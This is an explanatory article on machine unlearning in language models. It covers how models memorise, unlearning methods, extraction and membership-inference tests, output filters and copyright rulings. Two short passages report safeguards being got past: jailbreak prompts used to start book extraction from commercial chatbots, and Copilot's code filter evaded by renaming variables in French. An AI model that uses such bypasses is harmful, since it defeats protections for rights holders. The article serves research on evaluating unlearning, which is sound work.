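# What It Means for a Model to Have Forgotten Information: Tests of Repetition, Inference, Association and Capability

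## How a model holds information, and what forgetting could mean

Forgetting in a neural network is the loss of information the network once held. It can happen by accident, when training on new material degrades what the network learned earlier, or on purpose, when a developer tries to remove something from a finished model, which is called machine unlearning. Much of the early interest in unlearning came from the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Developers and researchers have since proposed it for copyrighted text and for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Whether a model has forgotten something depends a good deal on how it is tested, because a model may fail to produce a fact in one setting and still produce it in another.

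An invented case helps to keep the different checks apart. Suppose a language model's training text included several pages about a novelist named Ana Velde, and some of them said she was born in Tartu, Estonia. She now asks the developer to make the model forget her birthplace.

### From text to parameters

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given "Ana Velde was born in", a model might put 60% on "Tartu", 10% on "Tallinn", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write an answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it.

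These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, which are set by training. A training program feeds the network a passage, measures how badly it predicted each token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true token more probable. The usual measure, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. If "Tartu" had a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 60% it is about 0.5. The sentence about Ana Velde leaves only a tiny change spread over many parameters, and every later passage changes those parameters again.

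The network has no room for a copy of all its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. If the same rate holds at that size, the model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one two-thousandth of its training text.

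Nobody can delete a fact from a model as a clerk would blank a field in a database, because the parameters that make "Tartu" likely after Ana Velde's name also help to predict other cities, other novelists and ordinary grammar. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that developers have no clean way to find one training example in the parameters and remove it. A developer can instead delete the example from the training text and train a new model, at great expense.

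### Memorising and generalising

A correct answer does not prove that a model has memorised it. Morris and colleagues describe a training text that contains the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that later prints those digits may have memorised the line, or it may have learned to multiply. They distinguish unintended memorisation, which is information the model retains about a particular dataset, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produces such data.

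To separate the two, they compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the subject. The amount of a text that the trained model has memorised is the number of bits by which it shortens the text's encoding, compared with using the reference model alone. The length of an encoding in bits is roughly the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability. Suppose a reference model has information about Estonia but not about Ana Velde, and gives "Tartu" a probability of 1 in 1,000 as her birthplace, which takes about 10 bits to encode. If the trained model gives it a probability of 1 in 2, which takes 1 bit, then the trained model holds about 9 bits of information about her birthplace beyond general knowledge.

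When Morris and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of real text, the models memorised until their capacity was full. After that, unintended memorisation fell as the models learned general patterns instead. So a typical fact in a large model is partly memorised and partly guessable from such patterns. Someone who asks for the fact to be forgotten may or may not specify whether the model should still be able to guess it.

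### Losing information by accident

Researchers call accidental loss "catastrophic forgetting." *MSSR* (2026) describes a language model that is trained on one task after another and gets worse at the earlier tasks as it learns the later ones.

Forgetting can affect some parts of a model more than others. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of several models during further training to find out which parts were responsible. Forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings, the parameters that turn the network's last internal state into a score for each token. The embeddings most affected were those of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A model trained for months on Korean text might therefore become worse at producing "Tartu" because the word never came up. A change to the training procedure prevented between 39% and 68% of the forgetting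 in the seven configurations that trained stably. Repairing the affected parameters afterwards recovered less than 5%.

Catastrophic forgetting is normally an accident, but some unlearning methods try to use it deliberately. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) lists the methods that entrants tried in a 2023 unlearning competition, and one was to keep training on everything except the unwanted data and hope the model would forget that data.

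### Deciding what should go

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose information the model should lose, and a retain set, whose information it should keep. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call the training data D and the forget set F, so the retain set is D without F. They would reserve "unlearning" for procedures that produce a model close to one trained only on the retain set. Most researchers use the term more loosely, for any deliberate attempt to make a trained model forget chosen information without retraining it from scratch.

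Developers often don't already have the forget set, although the notation suggests they do. Ana Velde's birthplace may appear in a publisher's catalogue, two interviews and a festival programme, and she cannot list them all. Liu notes that the fact that Joe Biden was the American president is similarly scattered across news articles, books and casual messages, and asks whether forgetting Biden should include forgetting the colour of his cat. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tested the problem by starting from requests to stop reproducing particular songs and books, and assembling forget sets to match. Their most effective way of choosing the data almost eliminated the continuations named in the requests, but it also suppressed many that nobody had asked to remove and, for some models, damaged general ability.

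### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that are often both called unlearning. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Suppression makes a model less likely to output certain information, though its parameters may still hold it.

Removing information from a model and keeping it out of the answers users see are different things, and neither guarantees the other. A developer could put a filter between the model and its users that blocks any answer containing both "Velde" and "Tartu". Users would stop seeing Ana Velde's birthplace, but the model's parameters would not change. A developer could also delete every page about Velde from the training data and retrain, and the new model might still answer "Tartu" to someone who mentions that she is an Estonian novelist who grew up in a university town. Bogen and colleagues note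 that a model trained without a particular telephone number can still generate it, because it has learned what telephone numbers look like.

Which goal matters depends on why the information should be forgotten. If a law requires a company to remove someone's data from the training set, a filter probably does not satisfy it. If the worry is that a chatbot will recite a song, a filter that blocks the lyrics may be enough.

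### Three modes of forgetting

Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, draw on the philosophy of knowledge to sort forgetting into three modes, from strongest to weakest. They count a system as knowing something if it has encoded it in a way that lets it retrieve it or act on it, whether or not the system has beliefs.

A system can **never know** a piece of information, or it can **forget it exactly**, which means ending up just as if it had never had it. In one real case, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and trained the model from scratch. The new version had much more difficulty producing such images. However, copies of version 1.5 stayed in circulation, so even exact forgetting in one model did not remove the information from the world.

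**Knowing and then forgetting imperfectly.** The developer modifies the trained model to reduce the influence of the data, but cannot guarantee that the information will never resurface. Aslam and colleagues imagine a man named Dorian, whom anonymous posts falsely accused of fraud. The posts are gone from the web, but a language model has linked his unusual name to them. He wants that link removed and the rest left alone, including the fact that he is a skilled gardener.

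In **suppression**, a model knows something but does not act on it. Aslam and colleagues say that this is not strictly forgetting. For example, when users found that GitHub's programming assistant Copilot could reproduce public code almost exactly, GitHub added a filter to block exact matches and left the model's learned patterns in place.

Aslam and colleagues argue that even a perfect filter would not make the third mode as good as the first. They compare it to a state that records its citizens' movements and promises never to look at the records. The citizens can reasonably object to the records themselves. That seems right for personal data, though the argument has less force where the only harm comes from the model's outputs.

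A single answer does not show why a model fails to give a fact. A model might output "I don't know where Ana Velde was born" because it never had the information, because it has partly lost it, or because developers trained it to refuse.

### Three unlearning methods

Most experiments on forgetting in language models modify a trained model directly, and three methods come up repeatedly.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, shifting the parameters to make the tokens of the forget set less probable instead of more. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that it often ends in what they call catastrophic collapse. The updates do not weaken once the tokens have become improbable, so the parameters keep changing until the model writes gibberish. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

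Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a remedy. It updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies each update by a weight, 2r<sup>β</sup>/(1 + r<sup>β</sup>). Here r is the probability the model now gives to the unwanted answer divided by the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a positive setting the developer chooses. The weight starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely, so the model drifts from its original state much more slowly than under gradient ascent.

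Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. Li, Pan and colleagues designed it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to remove hazardous knowledge. They pick a layer and a fixed random direction, then train the model so that text from the forget set produces activations pointing in that direction. A second term in the loss keeps the activations for the retain set near their original values. Later layers can then extract little useful information from the forget-set text. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that the model becomes less confident in the tokens it generates and gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

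Researchers disagree about which of these methods are meant to remove information. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) class gradient ascent and NPO as methods meant to remove it and RMU as one meant to suppress it. Yoon and colleagues instead class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, because both lower the probability of chosen outputs, and describe RMU as obfuscation. Ren and colleagues concede that no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes anything, and that no direct evidence shows that it does. A method's purpose is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and the only way to know the effect is to test the resulting model.

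### The tests, applied to Ana Velde

Invented people are useful for tests of forgetting because the experimenter knows exactly what the model learned about them. In *Compared to What?*, for example, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birth cities of 108 fictional people, then tried to make the models forget 48 of those cities.

Two additions to the example cover the remaining tests. The retain set says that Ana Velde has a twin brother, Mart, and that Mart was born in Tartu. The developer has deleted nothing about Mart, so anyone who assumes that twins share a birthplace can work out Ana's. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) concerns facts like this, which a model no longer recalls directly but which can still be recovered from related knowledge. The pages about Ana Velde also contributed slightly to the model's broader ability to write about Estonian literature.

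The tests differ in what the tester needs to run them. Li and colleagues note that someone who uses a model through its developer's interface may receive its output and the scores behind each token, but not its activations. Reading activations requires the model's parameters, which only the developer has unless the model is open for download. Several tests also require a never-taught model, which is a comparison model trained in the same way but without the forget set. When the model is large, training one is usually too expensive.

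| Test | What the tester asks about Ana Velde | What counts as forgetting | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Given the opening of a page about her, does the model produce the exact rest? | The continuation does not reproduce the page | Text output and a copy of the page |
| Resemblance | Does the model treat the pages about her as a never-taught model would? | The tester cannot tell the two models apart, or judge that the pages were in the training data | Output probabilities and a never-taught model |
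| Questions | Where was she born? (in several wordings) | "Tartu" comes up no more often than chance or a never-taught model would give | Text output; probabilities allow a finer score |
| Deduction | Does her birthplace follow from what the model still says about Mart? | "Tartu" does not follow from the remaining facts | Text output, a list of related facts and a set of rules |
| Association | Can a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, read "Tartu" from them when the model processes her name? | The probe does no better than on a never-taught model | Parameters and activations |
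| Relearning | After a little further training, how quickly does "Tartu" return? | It returns no faster than a never-taught model learns it | Permission to train a copy, and a never-taught model |
| Capability | Can the model still write competently about Estonian novelists? | Performance falls to the level of a model that lacks the skill | Text output on a large set of tasks |

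## Stopping a model from repeating text word for word

The simplest check for forgetting is to give a model the opening of a text from its training data and compare its output with the real continuation. This is also the standard measure of memorisation in research papers and in the reports developers publish with new models. The check suits a songwriter who wants a chatbot to stop printing her lyrics, but it is less suited to Ana Velde, who objects to a fact and cares little about its wording.

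### Exact and approximate completion

A tester usually takes 100 tokens of training text and gives the model the first 50 as a prompt. If the model's next 50 tokens (about 38 words) match the rest of the text exactly, the model has completed the passage verbatim. Most testers use greedy decoding, in which the software picks the most probable token at every step. The output is then the same on every run, so one run per passage is enough.

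As with the digits of 2<sup>100</sup>, a completion does not prove that the model memorised the text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) use the word "extraction" only when there is proof that the completed passage was in the training data.

Requiring an exact match also misses near-verbatim copies. A model that prints a page of a novel with one comma missing fails this test, though no reader would say it had forgotten the page. Testers therefore often allow some edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the original. Turning "that spring" into "in the spring" takes two edits. If the tolerance is five edits in 50 tokens, for example, a 50-token passage counts as copied when the output is within five edits of it. A cruder method counts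 the positions at which the two texts differ, but one extra word near the start shifts all the later words, so they can be counted as different even when they were copied correctly.

Edit distance measures wording, so it can mislead when the request is to remove a fact. Suppose that after unlearning, a model recites the publisher's biography of Ana Velde perfectly, except that it gives her birthplace as "Tallinn" instead of "Tartu". A tester would score this as a near-verbatim copy, one edit from the original, even though it no longer contains her correct birthplace.

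### Trying the same opening many times

Greedy decoding poorly represents what users see, because chatbots normally choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) accounts for this by defining a passage as extractable if a given number of attempts would produce it at least once with at least a given probability. If one attempt produces the passage with probability q, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

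Suppose a developer has used NPO to make a model forget the publisher's biography. At the birthplace, the model now gives "Tallinn" a probability of 60% and the correct answer, "Tartu", 20%. If it produces "Tartu", it reproduces the rest of the passage word for word 5% of the time. Greedy decoding always gives "Tallinn", so the passage looks forgotten. But a random sample reproduces the passage with probability 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. Over 100 samples, the probability of at least one exact copy is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

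*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of attempts needed for a chosen probability of success. A 95% chance of seeing the biography requires 299 attempts, so a few hundred users typing the same opening would be enough.

The tester can calculate q without drawing these samples, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying together the probabilities of all its tokens. However, many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities.

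*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token passage as extracted when q is at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. This threshold is strict because q is the product of 50 token probabilities. To reach it, a model must give the true tokens a probability of about 87% on average (the geometric mean), which almost never happens unless it has memorised the passage.

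Random sampling can be a weaker test than greedy decoding. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, while random sampling reproduces it only about 0.5% of the time. Someone who drew 20 random samples would probably see no copy.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 1 13B, a model Meta released in 2023, with the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text and had a probability of 14.8%. The exact text had a probability of 14.3%, and another near match had 6.7%. A test that required an exact greedy match would therefore count the model as failing to reproduce the passage. But when sampled, the model would produce Fitzgerald's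 exact words about one time in seven, and one of these three versions about 36% of the time.

Adding up the probabilities of all near copies of a passage takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts lie within two replacements of any 50-token passage. Estimating a total near 0.1% by random sampling takes roughly 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead use a search that keeps a small set of partial continuations, typically 20. At each step, it extends them by one token and keeps the 20 most probable results. They then add up the probabilities of the finished texts that fall within the tolerance. The search misses some copies, so the total is a lower bound, but it takes only about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

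On Wikipedia text, this raised the share of passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B, an open model from 2025, from 1.42% to 2.57%. In some of their experiments, the model had no chance of reproducing a passage exactly but more than an 85% chance of reproducing it almost exactly. An unlearning method that changed one token in such a passage would get a perfect score on a test that counts only exact matches.

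### How much of a book a model can repeat

An average over random training passages reveals little about any particular work. To measure individual books, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated how likely each model was to reproduce the second half of the window when given the first. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 overlapping passages.

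Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either whole or in part. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in July 2024, which had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. The researchers generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from only its first few words.

A result for one book does not apply to another book or another model. A model that could never repeat a book will pass a repetition test for unlearning without having forgotten anything. Jha and Allouah therefore measure each model before unlearning and use only works for which it can already complete at least 5% of the passages.

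Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to converse instead of continuing a text, and add safeguards against reciting copyrighted work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial chatbots between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States, and the researchers had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. As a control, they also tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended.

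The researchers gave the model a short opening from each book and compared everything it generated with the full text. To rule out coincidence, they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that came in the right order. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

| Model (all from 2025) | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Jailbreak needed to start |
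|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They are also far from typical, since most attempts on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of four books, two of them in the public domain. No model got past the first step with the control or with *The Duchess War*, a romance novel among the original thirteen.

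Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. The run stopped there because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a refusal does not show that the rest of the book is absent from the model. The refusal may be suppression, as described in the previous section.

The scoring also counts only output that is close to the original wording. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output retold events from the book's opening with the same characters. Such copying might matter to a court, and it would matter to someone who wanted the model to forget the story.

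### Filters that block exact copies

A developer can stop a model from repeating training text exactly without changing its parameters. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that checks each new token before accepting it. If the token would complete a run of ten tokens (a 10-gram) that appears in the training data, the software sets its probability to zero and picks another.

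Checking every token against hundreds of gigabytes of text would be far too slow, so the method stores the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a run it contains but occasionally flags one it does not. Keeping only runs that occurred repeatedly let the filter for an 800-gigabyte training set fit into 1.6 gigabytes, but it also means that the guarantee against exact copying covers only those runs.

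Altered copies pass the filter because it requires only one change in every ten tokens. After the filter swaps a token, the nine tokens before it still strongly predict the original text, so the model usually returns to it. Ippolito and colleagues saw outputs that matched the originals except for a misspelling, a different space or an "&" in place of "and". The filter did make outputs less similar to the originals on average. Many of the remaining near copies were lists of numbers.

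GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had a similar weakness. Its filter blocked suggestions that matched roughly 150 characters of public code. With the filter on, Copilot would not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. When the researchers translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot wrote out the function with French names.

Exact matching also undercounts memorisation when there is no filter. Ippolito and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment but accepted near copies, which they defined by a score for shared short phrases. They found up to twice as many memorised passages. They warn that their cut-off is rough and that a human reader might not agree that all of these passages were memorised.

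A paraphrase is even harder to catch. Suppose the publisher's biography says, "Ana Velde was born in Tartu and grew up above her father's bookshop." A model might write, "A native of Tartu, Velde spent her childhood over the shop where her father sold books." The two sentences share no run of ten tokens and are far apart in edit distance, so a filter would let the second through and a tester would record no copy, but any reader would still learn where she was born.

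Stopping only the word-for-word repetition may be the right outcome for a song or a novel. Jha and Allouah argue that a model that has stopped reciting a book should still be able to answer questions about it, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. They wrote 12,088 such questions to check that unlearning had preserved this knowledge. Ana Velde, by contrast, wants the fact removed, even if the model can still recite the publisher's prose.

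### Completing text that is no longer in the training data

The test can also wrongly suggest that a deleted text is still in the training data. Liu and colleagues trained several models with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The largest had 2.8 billion parameters. They took the first 50 tokens of every document, gave each model the first 25, and recorded which passages it completed exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of them. The researchers then deleted those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

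The new models still completed many of the deleted passages, up to 40% when the researchers had removed only exact 50-token copies. When the researchers instead deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the models still reproduced about 1% word for word. The rates were fairly stable across model sizes.

Here the developers had removed the passages and retrained the model, but a user who gave it the opening lines would see no difference from before. This complicates the definition behind the next section, which treats a text as forgotten once the model has been retrained without it.

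The model learned many of these completions from near-duplicates. The researchers picked some of the surviving passages at random and searched the original training data for similar text. In every case, they found a close copy that the exact filter had missed because of a small difference.

Shorter pieces of other surviving passages remained in the training data. A document that quotes half of a famous speech may contain several 20-token runs from the passage but no 50-token copy of it. A filter that looks for 50-token runs leaves these shorter runs in place, and a model can learn the full passage from overlapping pieces.

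Under the strictest filter, most of the remaining passages were predictable, such as a list that counts upwards in Roman numerals. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the same openings to a model they had trained on entirely different documents. This second model was more likely to complete the passages that remained after strict filtering. They found no case in which a model had creatively produced a distinctive passage by itself, although they tested no model with more than 2.8 billion parameters.

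These results are a problem for the usual definition of training data. Researchers commonly count a passage as a member of a training set if the two share an n-gram. If n is 50, a passage counts as absent even when the training data is full of its near-duplicates. If n is small, passages that were never in the training data count as present, because many texts share short runs of words.

Jha and Allouah found that five-word runs that also occur elsewhere in one training corpus cover 94% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Runs of 25 words still cover 56%. The matches come from at least 147 documents, including a Python file and a review of a sandwich. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the corpus was assembled, but it quotes a poem from 1910, and seven-word runs from the corpus cover about 20% of the song. A rule based on seven-word matches would therefore count the song as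 training data.

A developer could also exploit the definition. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for their models to have seen, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing tokens with random ones at different positions, so that a search of the training data would find no long run from the original. After a little training on copies with half of their tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed one of the texts exactly.

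Liu and colleagues conclude that no better choice of n would fix this, because overlap ignores the other ways information about a text can reach a model. A developer can truthfully report that a search finds no copy of a book in the training data, even though the model can still recite it. A model's completion of a long and distinctive passage is still good evidence that some version of the passage was in the data, since every surviving completion the researchers traced had closely similar text there, but it does not prove that a particular page was included.

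### Memorised text in court

Papers on extraction now come up regularly in copyright lawsuits. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that the people who cite them do not always check whether the evidence came from a valid procedure, or whether it supports their claim.

Much of the argument is about whether a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of that work, whatever it outputs. Cooper and colleagues explain that this matters in the United States because courts there can order the destruction of infringing copies, as they have done with bootleg DVDs. If a model counts as an infringing copy, a court could in principle order its destruction too, even if a filter keeps the work out of its outputs.

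In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), decided on 4 November, the English High Court rejected the photograph agency's argument that the parameters of the image generator Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The law firm Wiggin (2025) reports Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's finding that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works", and that its parameters are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

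The ruling is narrow because Getty had dropped two of its claims. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty dropped the claim about training because that claim lacked a sufficient link to the United Kingdom. It dropped the claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, so suppression was enough to end that claim. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the question of Stability's liability to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

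A regional court in Munich reached the opposite conclusion, also in November 2025. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that its chatbot reproduced in response to simple prompts. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court ruled that both the lyrics in the output and the memorised lyrics in the model can be infringing copies. The case was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026.

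The Munich court took the same view of music on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court barred Suno from producing close imitations of six well-known German songs without permission. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must also pay damages.

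The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), citing a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists memorisation in the model as an infringement in itself, separate from the model's outputs. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a copy of the picture or recording. On that view, a company that filters its model's outputs can still infringe copyright if the model has memorised the work.

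The Munich and London rulings conflict on the law, and The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between them, but the facts also differed. The English judge's summary, quoted in TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes a model that "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". That would be a strange description of Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce passages of *Harry Potter*. An English court considering a model like Llama could probably reach a different result without rejecting the Getty decision.

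American courts have so far had less evidence to consider. Ahmed and colleagues describe two decisions that found training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. In both, the judges noted that the authors had not produced compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their work. Even with such evidence, a court would have to decide how often a model must repeat a text before it matters. Cooper and colleagues chose their 0.1% threshold as scientific evidence of memorisation, and accept that the law may require a higher one. If a user needs thousands of attempts to extract a passage, the practical harm may be small.

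The European Union's highest court may also address model outputs. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. This opinion does not bind the judges.

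## Resemblance to a model that never saw the data

A model that has stopped reciting a page can still give its sentences a higher probability than it gives to new text of the same kind. A stricter test compares the model with one that was never trained on the page. If the developer deleted every page that mentions Ana Velde's birthplace and trained the model again from scratch, those pages would have no influence on the new parameters. By this test, unlearning has worked if nobody can distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call retraining the "gold standard", but they doubt that it always deserves the name.

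### The standard in symbols

Training a model twice on the same data gives two slightly different models, because training usually starts from random parameters and shuffles the data. The standard therefore compares the distribution of models a developer might get by unlearning with the distribution they might get by retraining.

As before, D is the training data, F is the forget set and D∖F is the retain set. A is the training procedure, and A(D) is the model it produces. U is the unlearning procedure, which takes the trained model, the data and the forget set, and returns U(A(D), D, F). Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

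Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S]

The set S can represent any property a tester might check. For example, S could contain every model that gives "Tartu" a probability above 50% as Ana Velde's birthplace. If 1% of retraining runs produce such a model by chance, then 1% of exact unlearning runs must do so too.

Retraining meets this standard by definition. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to meet it with less computation. The developer splits the data into several parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their answers. After a deletion request, only the network that used the deleted data needs retraining. The developer has to set this up before training, so it doesn't help with an existing model.

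A looser version of the standard allows a small difference. Write X for the unlearned model and Y for the retrained one. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every S,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ  and  Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[X ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) interprets it as a limit on how much information about a person someone could extract from the model, and δ (delta) as an allowance for the chance that this limit fails. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.1, and between 0.9% and 1.1% of unlearning runs may produce a model that favours "Tartu". If ε is 5, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 148, and about 99% of runs could produce such a model without breaking the guarantee. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) points out that when both numbers are zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning again.

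Researchers borrowed this formula from differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that no one person's data can change the result much. They call an unlearning method certified if it comes with a proof that it satisfies the formula. Gradient ascent has no such proof. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), most of the existing proofs assume a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley, and only a handful cover the more complicated losses of neural networks.

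Ren and colleagues define the goal for language models as making the unlearned model's output probabilities as close as possible to the retrained model's. This is easier to test, but it sets no requirement for the parameters, so a developer could in principle meet it by adding an instruction to every prompt, which is suppression.

### Membership inference

Few testers can train hundreds of models to compare two distributions, so most check a consequence of the standard. If an unlearned model matches a never-taught one, nobody should be able to tell from its behaviour that the forget set was ever in the training data. Membership inference is an attempt to tell. The basic version in *Deep Unlearn* (2024) works like this:

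1. Collect the items in the forget set and an equal number of similar items that the model never saw. Here those would be the pages about Ana Velde, and pages about novelists who appear nowhere in the training data.
2. Run every item through the unlearned model and record the loss.
3. Use some of the items to train a small classifier that predicts, from the loss alone, which group an item belongs to.
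4. Try the classifier on the remaining items. An accuracy of 100% means that it separates the groups perfectly, and 50% means that it does no better than a coin toss.

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) counts unlearning as successful if the attacker can't tell the two groups apart.

Loss that is either too high or too low can distinguish the forget set from unseen data. Gradient ascent may raise the loss on the pages about Ana Velde far above the loss on unfamiliar pages, and a classifier can learn to detect the difference. If the unseen pages used for comparison all come from a later year, the classifier may instead learn to recognise newer writing, and would score well even on a model that had seen neither group.

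Comparing groups can also miss individual items. A biography full of stock phrases has a low loss even on a model that never saw it, while an odd page may have a high loss even after training. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) deals with this by considering one item at a time. The tester trains many extra models, called shadow models. In U-LiRA, the version for unlearning, some shadow models learn the item and then unlearn it, and the others never see it. The tester then checks which group the model under test resembles.

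Suppose the loss on one page about Ana Velde averages 2.0 in the shadow models that learned and unlearned it, and 2.4 in those that never saw it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. If the model under test has a loss of 2.1, that value is about 2.7 times as likely for a model that learned and unlearned the page as for one that never saw it. A tester who started from even odds would put the probability that the page was in the training data at 73%. Perfect unlearning would leave that probability at 50% for every item in the forget set, according to *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024). In the paper's experiments, U-LiRA nearly always beat a basic attack, even though the basic attack had the advantage of learning from the model under test.

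Shadow models take a lot of compute to train. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) defends attacks that need less compute on the ground that they generally rank unlearning methods in the same order as U-LiRA. That is enough for choosing between two methods, but not for telling Ana Velde that her pages have become undetectable, because a weak attack can fail on a model that a strong one would expose. Incentives add to the problem because, as *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) observes, someone who evaluates unlearning wants the attack to fail, while a real attacker wants it to succeed.

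Membership inference also tests only whether particular pages were in the training data, which is a narrower question than Ana Velde's. A model might pass this test on every page in the forget set and still produce "Tartu" because the developer overlooked a festival programme that mentions it.

### Auditing a guarantee

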